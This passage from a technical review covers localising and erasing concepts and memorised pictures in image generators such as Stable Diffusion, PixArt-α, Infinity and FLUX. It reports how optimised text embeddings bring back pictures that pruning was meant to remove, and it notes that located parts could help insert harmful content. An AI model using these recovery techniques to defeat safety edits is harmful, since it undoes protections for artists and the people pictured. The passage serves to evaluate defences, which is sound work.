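Researchers should include some settings chosen to make the method fail. A sunlit nursery is unlikely to bring Batman back after a swap, so if he still appears there, the method has probably missed an important part of the model. A swap that removes him from a dark city is stronger evidence, because that scene could bring him back. A third prompt could put Superman in the same city and feed the text "a character" to the positions located for Batman. If Superman disappears too, those positions handle named characters in general.

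### What the brute-force searches covered

Another way to check a ranking is to try all the alternatives. Both teams compared their method with a search they call brute force, but neither search came close to trying every alternative.

Zarei and colleagues chose six of PixArt-α's 28 blocks by attention contribution. These had about 85% of the effect of the best of 28 windows of six neighbouring blocks. Six blocks can be chosen from 28 in 376,740 ways, so the search covered about one in 13,500 of the possible sets. A scattered set, such as blocks 3, 9, 14, 15, 22 and 27, might remove much more of a style than either the chosen blocks or the best window.

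They report only the best window, so the 85% is hard to interpret. The ranking would be little better than choosing a window at random if a typical window had 80% of the best window's effect, but very good if a typical window had 20%.

Jiang and colleagues tested all 400 regions, each a combination of one layer and one scale, in a version of Infinity with 40 layers and 10 scales. The best result lowered the target score by 0.102, from 0.284 to 0.182, compared with a fall of 0.099 for LoCo. The search treated all positions in a region alike, so it did not test whether LoCo had picked the right positions within each scale.

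They do not say whether the best result came from one region or several together. Each layer contains 2.5% of the positions, so a single region contains at most that share. If the result came from one region, that region slightly outperformed LoCo with at most half as many positions, so the concept is more concentrated than LoCo's map suggests. If it came from several, the search was not exhaustive, because there are 79,800 possible pairs of regions alone.

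Both searches also used CLIP to help choose the winning region. If that region mainly controls the brightness of the sky, close agreement with it is not reassuring.

### How stable the locations are

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether LoCo selects the same positions each time. For four concepts, they compared the top 5% of positions across 100 seeds, across 20 prompts, and between different concepts. The table gives the overlap (intersection divided by union).

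| Concept | Between seeds | Between prompts | With other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 89.4% | 84.2% | 4.1% |
| Batman | 91.2% | 85.7% | 3.8% |
| Nudity | 87.5% | 81.4% | 5.2% |
| Eiffel Tower | 90.1% | 83.6% | 4.5% |
| Average | 89.6% | 83.7% | 4.4% |

To interpret these figures, we need to know how much two random selections would overlap. If each contains a share p of the positions, they have p² in common on average, and their union contains 2p − p². The expected overlap is therefore approximately:

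p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p) = 0.05 / 1.95 ≈ 2.6%

An overlap of 83.7% is far above this. It means that two prompts that put the same concept in different settings share about 91% of their selected positions, compared with about 94.5% for two seeds. Nobody has tested whether the positions that differ affect the picture.

The overlap between different concepts is only 1.7 times what chance would produce, which is surprisingly low. The maps should be more alike, because Jiang and colleagues place most of the signal for these concepts in the same early scales, and because people and towers both tend to be in the middle of the picture. The concepts may use different layers, and the full maps would show whether they do.

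The overlap also counts every selected position equally, even though a few early ones may account for most of the signal. Two selections could share thousands of late positions but differ on the few that determine whether Batman appears. Weighting each position by its score would correct this.

The larger limitation is the choice of concepts. Van Gogh, Batman, nudity and the Eiffel Tower have very little in common, so their locations should overlap little even if the method can't separate similar concepts. A stricter test would compare Batman with Superman, or Van Gogh with Monet. If the locations for Batman and Superman overlapped by 80%, the map would be locating caped superheroes in general rather than Batman specifically.

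The test between prompts is also fairly easy to pass, because its settings vary but none were chosen to cause errors. If most Batman prompts have artificial light and most Eiffel Tower prompts have daylight, the settings could partly explain both the high overlap within each concept and the low overlap between the two.

A crossed comparison would show whether the location follows the character or the scene. The researcher would make one map each for Batman in a desert, Batman in a dark city and Superman in a dark city. The location follows the character if the two Batman maps are the most alike, and the scene if the two dark-city maps are the most alike.

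### A few neurons for one memorised picture

A stable location is reassuring only if it also matters when the model produces the concept in a different way. The most detailed test of this concerns memorised pictures. Some captions make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce one training picture almost pixel for pixel, whatever the seed.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, claimed that a handful of neurons are often responsible. A neuron here is one output of a cross-attention value layer. Their method, NeMo, works in two stages:

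1. Find neurons whose activity on a memorised caption is far outside their normal range. Switch them off, and lower the bar for "far outside" until the model stops behaving as if it had memorised the picture.
2. Switch the neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then one by one. Drop any that turn out not to be needed.

Comparing the first denoising step across seeds is a quick way to detect memorisation. The step is unusually similar from seed to seed when the model is going to generate a memorised picture.

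NeMo was applied to 500 memorised captions. For pictures that the model copied exactly, it located a median of four neurons, and 28 captions depended on a single neuron. Switching these neurons off lowered the similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. LoCo's test lacks this kind of matched control.

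Some neurons were each linked to several pictures, including one linked to pictures of people and another to podcast covers. Together, these two accounted for 17% of the exactly copied captions.

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, reached a similar conclusion about different parts of the network. They adapted Wanda, a method for pruning language models, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input. Removing about 1% of the weights in the second layer of each feed-forward network greatly reduced copying. They found very similar sets of weights when they used different groups of ten memorised captions.

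### The same picture by other routes

All five NeMo researchers later challenged the claim in *Finding Dori*, written with Antoni Kowalczuk (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether the pictures were still in the model after pruning. To test this, they searched for a new text embedding that would make a pruned model produce a training picture again. They started from the original caption's embedding and allowed 50 steps. At each step, they added noise to the training picture, had the model predict that noise, and adjusted the embedding to reduce the error. The model's weights stayed fixed.

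They counted a picture as reproduced if at least one of ten seeds gave a similarity above 0.7.

| Model and pictures | Reproduced from the caption | Reproduced from a new embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, memorised pictures | 98% | not reported |
| Original model, other training pictures | 0% | 0% |
| NeMo's neurons removed, memorised pictures | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda's weights removed, memorised pictures | 0% | 72% |

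The second row is a control for the possibility that an embedding, with enough adjustment, could describe any picture in detail, whether or not the model had memorised it. Adjusting an embedding for 50 steps almost never reproduced a picture that the model had not memorised (another of the paper's measurements gives 2% instead of 0%), and doing so reliably took more than 500 steps. Most of the memorised pictures had therefore survived the pruning. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, new embeddings reproduced 100% of the tested pictures after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

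When Kowalczuk and colleagues pruned 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1%, the pictures did not reappear, but the model's general ability got much worse. Repeating NeMo on the new embeddings, which removed more neurons each time, still left the model vulnerable.

### How strong the case against locality is

Kowalczuk and colleagues give three further arguments that memorisation is not local. For the first, they chose one memorised picture and started the search from 100 random embeddings. All 100 searches found an embedding that triggers the picture, and these embeddings were even more spread out than the starting points. The picture therefore has triggers throughout the embedding space, and blocking the one near the caption does little to block the others.

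The second argument is that these 100 embeddings produce very different activations. With the starting noise held fixed, the average distance between activations at the first denoising step was about as large as for captions of 100 different memorised pictures. For the layers that NeMo examines, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they multiply the text embedding by a fixed matrix, so widely different embeddings will usually give widely different outputs wherever the picture is stored. Activations in the feed-forward layers that Wanda prunes also depend on the image, and in those layers the distances were slightly smaller for the single picture than for the 100 different ones.

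Third, the pruning methods selected different weights for different embeddings of the same picture. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, where it was about 0.6. NeMo's figures overstate its consistency, because it selects nothing in three of the seven layers and Kowalczuk and colleagues count two empty selections as perfect agreement.

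An overlap of 0.5 would still be about 100 times what two random selections of 1% would produce. But the overlap was about as high between captions for different memorised pictures, which is more damaging because it means the selected weights are not specific to one picture. They may handle memorised pictures in general, which would also fit Chavhan and colleagues' finding that different groups of captions lead to similar weights.

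Kowalczuk and colleagues also note that NeMo and Wanda identify different layers. Part of this difference was inevitable, because NeMo searches cross-attention layers and Wanda searches feed-forward networks.

Hintersdorf and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism in 2024. They wrote that their neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as its convolutional layers, carry it out. On this reading, NeMo found a local route from one caption to the picture, and it was a mistake to treat blocking that route as removing the picture.

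### Do concepts behave like memorised pictures?

The same mistake is easy to make with Batman, because LoCo and the contribution score both start from ordinary prompts that name him. If other embeddings can produce him through other blocks, as they can produce a memorised picture, both methods would miss those blocks.

Results for memorised pictures may not carry over to concepts. A memorised picture is a single arrangement of pixels attached to one caption, while Batman appears in many poses and under several names. This variety might spread the concept over more of the model, which would make the problem worse. But the model also has to combine Batman with deserts, nurseries and watercolour, which may require a more reusable representation than one fixed picture does. Hintersdorf and colleagues leave to future work whether a version of NeMo could locate concepts.

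Tools designed for concepts also work badly on memorised pictures. After applying ESD or Concept Ablation, two methods for removing concepts, new embeddings could still reproduce 98% and 97% of the memorised pictures, respectively. An attack designed to recover removed concepts failed to bring back memorised pictures after pruning. Because a memorised picture returns with its whole background, these experiments cannot show whether a location belongs to the subject or the scene.

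A researcher could run the same kind of search on a concept. The selected blocks in PixArt-α would keep receiving "a character walking through a desert", while the search adjusted the embedding that the other blocks receive to try to make Batman appear. If the search succeeded, it would show that the other blocks can draw him without the selected ones.

The control would be harder than for memorised pictures, because a model that had never seen Batman might still draw him from an embedding that describes "a man in a black cape and a mask with pointed ears". The researcher would need to run the same search for an invented character of similar complexity and check that the search takes many more steps. A simpler test would be to use other names, such as "the Dark Knight", in the blocks that still receive the concept prompt.

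### Planting a concept in known blocks

All these tests are indirect because nobody knows which parts of the generator truly cause the concept. In their benchmark papers, Zarei and colleagues list this lack of ground truth as a limitation and suggest synthetic datasets with known locations. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge the problem and suggest building synthetic models whose structure is known mathematically.

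A similar test has been run on language models. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) planted information in chosen weights, then checked whether localisation methods could find those weights. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes this benchmark, called INJ, and a second one, DEL, which tests the methods in more realistic conditions. The methods could identify neurons that contribute to a memorised passage, but removing those neurons often affected other memorised passages too, so even correctly located neurons may not be exclusive to one passage.

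The same approach should work for image generators. A researcher could invent a character called Zorvan, choose three of PixArt-α's 28 blocks at random, and train only those blocks to draw him. Restoring their original weights would return the model to its earlier state, so everything it had learned about Zorvan must depend on those three blocks. Ranking all 28 blocks by their contribution should then put the three at the top. A random ranking would have a 1 in 3,276 chance of doing so.

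Jiang and colleagues could already do this at a finer level. For personalisation, they train small additions to the network that act only at selected layers, scales and positions. They use LoCo's map to select these locations, but they could instead select them at random and test whether LoCo finds them.

A planted character like Zorvan is an imperfect substitute for Batman. The model learned Batman alongside everything else, while Zorvan would be added later and confined to three blocks. A method might find Zorvan easily and still miss much of Batman. Failing to find Zorvan would be more informative than finding it, because a character confined to so few blocks should be easy to find.

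The experiment could also include a known context. After training the first three blocks on Zorvan in varied settings, the researcher would freeze them and train three others to add green fog whenever the prompt names him. His name would then affect both groups of blocks. Replacing it with "a character" would remove both Zorvan and the fog, so a ranking based on his name could not separate the two groups.

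Swapping the prompt in one group at a time could separate them, if the researcher measures the character and the fog separately. A swap in the first group should remove Zorvan and leave the fog, and a swap in the second should do the reverse. CLIP was not trained on pictures of Zorvan, so the researcher would have to train a detector on pictures of him with and without fog, so it doesn't learn to detect the fog instead.

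## Editing only the located parts of a model

An operator who wants a model to stop drawing Batman can change only the parts that a localisation method has selected, either by using a formula to rewrite their weights in one step or by training them further. The operator then checks whether the model still draws Batman and whether anything else has changed.

### Rewriting weights with a formula

In 2023, Basu and colleagues introduced DiffQuickFix, which rewrites the single text-encoder layer that causal tracing had identified. An edit takes less than a second, which they describe as 1,000 times faster than methods that fine-tune the model.

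Their 2024 method, LocoEdit, instead rewrites the key and value matrices in the few cross-attention layers that LocoGen selects. For each original matrix Ŵ, Basu and colleagues look for the new matrix W that minimises:

‖X_concept · W − X_neutral · Ŵ‖² + λ · ‖W − Ŵ‖²

The rows of X_concept are the vectors for the last token of the concept's name in a set of prompts, and X_neutral contains the corresponding vectors from the neutral prompts. The first part of the objective makes the layer treat "Van Gogh" the way it used to treat "a painting". The second keeps the matrix close to its old values, and λ sets the balance between the two. A formula gives the solution directly, without training.

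LocoEdit successfully edited styles, objects and facts in several versions of Stable Diffusion. It weakened styles less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL than in version 1.5. In the located layers of version 1.5, the researchers also tried switching off only the 50 or 100 of 1,280 outputs that differed most between prompts with and without a style. Switching off more outputs removed more of the style but made the pictures worse.

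### Training a few blocks of PixArt-α

Zarei and colleagues trained PixArt-α to stop imitating the styles of the 30 artists it imitates best. They generated pictures from neutral prompts, relabelled them with prompts that name the artist, and trained only the five highest-ranked of the model's 28 blocks on these pairs. The model therefore learned to respond to the artist's name as it would to "a painting".

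After 200 steps, training only the selected blocks removed the styles about as well as training the whole model, and did less damage to other concepts. It was also 15 to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory. The speedup is modest, probably because every block still has to run and the training signal has to travel back to the earliest selected block.

They also tested DreamBooth, a personalisation method that teaches a model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from three to five photographs. They located the general concept "dog" and trained nine blocks. The pictures followed their prompts better than those made after full training, and other kinds of dog, such as huskies, kept more of their own appearance.

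These comparisons don't isolate the effect of location, because the localised version also trains far fewer weights. Training fewer weights could by itself stop the model from adapting too closely to a handful of photographs. Training nine randomly chosen blocks might therefore give the same benefit, but Zarei and colleagues compare only with training all the blocks.

Training and swapping also use different numbers of blocks. Removing Van Gogh's style with a prompt swap took about 12 blocks. If training five blocks is enough to remove it, those blocks must be counteracting some of the style that other blocks still supply.

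### Training selected positions in Infinity

Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to the layers, scales and positions that LoCo selects in Infinity. In this model, a mistake at an early scale affects every later one, so they train each scale separately on coarser maps from the picture the original model generates from the neutral prompt. Given these maps and the concept prompt, the edited model learns to predict what the original model would predict from the neutral prompt. A second part of the training keeps the edited model's output unchanged for ten unrelated concepts.

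A position has no weights of its own, because each layer uses the same weights at every scale and position. For personalisation, the researchers solve this with a mask:

new output = old output + M · change

A LoRA adapter, a small trained addition to the layer, makes the change. The mask M is 1 at the selected combinations of layer, scale and position and 0 elsewhere. For removal, the paper describes only restricting the training signal to the selected locations. If the mask wasn't also used during generation, the trained adapter would affect every position in its layer.

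Fine-tuning reduced nudity detections from 211 to 75. The training-free swap had reduced them further, to 55, but it did much more damage to ordinary pictures, as measured by FID. To compute FID, a pretrained image classifier turns each picture into a list of features, and the researcher compares the means μ and covariances Σ of these features in real and generated pictures:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

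Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the two sets of pictures are more alike overall. On 10,000 ordinary captions, fine-tuning raised FID only from 29.3 to 29.9, compared with 52.4 for the swap.

The swap may have done so much damage because ordinary captions contain no concept to replace. Jiang and colleagues do not say what text the selected positions received in this test. If they always received "a person", they lost the caption even when the caption described a kitchen. Applying the swap only to prompts that name the concept would avoid this, but the operator would need a way to recognise such prompts.

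FID can't directly test the claim that the swap leaves the scene intact, because it doesn't compare each edited picture with its original.

The next table shows what happened when Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of Infinity. The CLIP scores are for ordinary captions.

| Parts trained | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 | – | – |
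| Whole model | 82 | 30.14 | 30.98 | 35 | 65 |
| Selected layers | 96 | 33.21 | 28.16 | 10 | 48 |
| Selected scales | 159 | 48.24 | 26.85 | 12 | 52 |
| Selected layers and scales | 87 | 31.87 | 30.04 | 8 | 45 |
| Layers, scales and positions, top 1% | 118 | 29.42 | 31.38 | 3 | 37 |
| Layers, scales and positions, top 3% | 88 | 29.68 | 31.24 | 4 | 39 |
| Layers, scales and positions, top 5% | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 | 6 | 40 |
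| Layers, scales and positions, top 10% | 59 | 32.14 | 29.88 | 10 | 42 |

Selecting by scale alone gave the worst results. This is surprising, because if 94.7% of the concept signal falls in the first two scales, training only those scales should have removed most of the nudity.

The rows probably also differ in how much of the model was trained, which Jiang and colleagues do not report. The amount matters, because in the last four rows training more positions removes more nudity and eventually does more damage. There is still some evidence that the choice of positions helps. Training the top 10% took as long as training the selected layers, but it left 59 detections instead of 96 and did slightly less damage.

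The comparison with editing the whole model is less informative. The whole-model version has the same detections, FID and CLIP score that Jiang and colleagues report for S-VARE, an earlier removal method. If they reused that result, the two versions may differ in how they were trained as well as in which parts they edit, for instance in whether they protect the ten unrelated concepts.

The same locations can also help someone who wants to insert harmful content.

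### When the localisation step does not fit the model

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) tested LocoEdit on newer models. LocoEdit's localisation step assumes that the text stays fixed as it passes through the model, which is true of Infinity but not of Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX.

For those two models, the researchers therefore chose layers by zero-ablation:

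1. Take 100 random captions of everyday photographs.
2. Set the keys and values to zero in three neighbouring attention layers, and measure how far the CLIP score falls.
3. Move the window along and repeat.
4. Choose the three layers with the largest average fall.

The procedure selected layers 18, 19 and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1, 2 and 3 in FLUX. It finds layers that matter for following captions in general and never uses the concept to be removed, so it selects the same layers for Van Gogh and for dogs. Zarei and colleagues' two-pass swap would have allowed a separate search for each concept in FLUX.

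Kumar and colleagues compared LocoEdit with UCE, an earlier formula-based method that edits every cross-attention layer (in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, every attention layer that receives text). They also tested their own method, which uses a transcoder in place of the layer that passes the text encoder's output to the image network. The method changes the transcoder features that are active on the concept's name so that the name has the same effect as an empty token.

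The vision-language model LLaVA classified the pictures. The researchers report how often it no longer recognised the removed concept. To make comparison with the unedited model easier, the table instead shows the share of pictures in which LLaVA still recognised the concept.

| Model | Removed concept | Unedited | LocoEdit | UCE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Style | 62.1% | 58.5% | 38.2% | 30.4% |
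| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Object | 94.3% | 62.1% | 15.6% | 32.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Style | 31.8% | 33.6% | 32.6% | 11.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Object | 95.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Infinity-2B | Style | 38.8% | 18.7% | 31.4% | 13.2% |
| Infinity-2B | Object | 95.6% | 14.3% | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Infinity-8B | Style | 63.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 14.6% |
| Infinity-8B | Object | 96.4% | 11.3% | 24.7% | 9.8% |

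There is no sign that LocoEdit removed any styles from FLUX. Its reported success rate for styles is 66.5%, but unedited FLUX already fails to produce the requested style in 68.2% of pictures. LocoEdit also had little effect on styles in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and it removed only about a third of the objects in both models. In Infinity, it removed most of the objects and at least half of the recognisable styles.

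LLaVA had to label every picture with one of ten styles or one of 20 objects, so it probably gave some pictures the removed concept's label by chance. The lowest percentages may therefore mean that the concept was almost completely removed.

The layers selected by zero-ablation in FLUX may be the wrong ones, or three layers may be too few. This type of formula can work in FLUX when applied to every layer, as UCE did, reducing recognition of the removed object to 12.6%.

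Kumar and colleagues also report that in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, they had to replace both the main text layer and the layer that processes the pooled text embedding. This suggests that the pooled embedding, a single vector, carries enough information to help produce a concept. In Infinity, they could leave the special start token unchanged.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

FID is a poor measure of damage to closely related concepts. Few ordinary captions mention Superman, so an edit that removed him along with Batman would hardly change the score. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built *EraseBench* to measure this damage, with more than 1,000 prompts covering over 100 concepts. They found that even leading removal methods worsened pictures of concepts that look similar to the removed one or are related to it in meaning.

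Kumar and colleagues' results show the same problem within one set of 20 objects. The next table gives LLaVA's accuracy on the remaining objects after an edit removed one.

| Model | Unedited | LocoEdit | UCE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3% | 85.8% | 82.2% | 93.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 95.3% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 96.6% |
| Infinity-2B | 95.6% | 68.1% | 69.3% | 84.5% |
| Infinity-8B | 96.4% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 95.7% |

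LocoEdit did the least damage in FLUX, but it also removed relatively little there. In Infinity, it removed objects well, but recognition of the other objects fell by more than 25 percentage points. Editing a few layers did not protect them any better than editing every layer with UCE.

When LocoEdit removed a style from Infinity-2B, recognition of objects also fell to 62.5%, compared with 74.3% with UCE. An edit limited to a few layers can still affect other concepts, because those layers process other words too, and changing their matrices can change how they respond to all of those words. The comparison doesn't show that local edits are worse in general, since UCE's formula includes a list of concepts to preserve and LocoEdit's does not.

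The damage also accumulates over successive edits. When Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten objects one after another, LocoEdit's combined score for removal and preservation fell by more than 30 points in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity-8B.

### Does a successful edit show that the location was right?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer changed a fact. The tracing results barely helped predict which layer was best to edit, and editing a layer could change a fact even when tracing had not located the fact there.

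The transcoder results suggest the same can happen in image models. Every word in the prompt passes through the layer that Kumar and colleagues replace, so there is no reason to think this layer stores what Van Gogh's paintings look like. Yet editing it removed his style and others more effectively than LocoEdit did in its selected layers. An edit can succeed by stopping the artist's name from reaching the parts of the model that use it.

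A failed edit also doesn't show that a location was wrong. In DeepFloyd, swapping the prompt in three layers removed concepts, but LocoEdit failed in the same layers, probably because its formula changes only the last token of the concept's name.

A fair test on an image model would keep the edit the same and change only its location. Basu and colleagues did something similar in 2023 and found that rewriting other self-attention layers in the text encoder did not remove the concept. This is good evidence that the location mattered for that edit. The edit may have worked only in the first layer because information about the name had spread to other tokens by the later ones. In Zaleska and colleagues' steering experiment in SD-XL, random layers did worse than the selected ones, but the experiment did not involve training. Jiang and colleagues' comparison with random positions might be the right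 test, but it is unclear whether they fine-tuned those positions.

Training an equal number of randomly chosen parts in the same way would test whether the choice of parts matters. For PixArt-α, a researcher could draw 20 random sets of five blocks and train each with the same pictures and settings as the five located blocks, stopping each run once the artist's style had become equally weak. The researcher would then compare the training time and the damage to other artists' styles. If the choice of blocks made no difference, the located set would have only a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. If a typical random set did just as well as the located one, the benefit would come from training fewer blocks, and the localisation step would be unnecessary.

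In Infinity, the random positions should come from the same layers and scales as the positions LoCo selects. The tests for both models should also include prompts that suggest the concept without naming it, because an edit may have blocked only the name.

If editing the located parts worked best, this would show only that they are a good place to edit. The concept could still come from other parts, because training can make the located parts cancel it.
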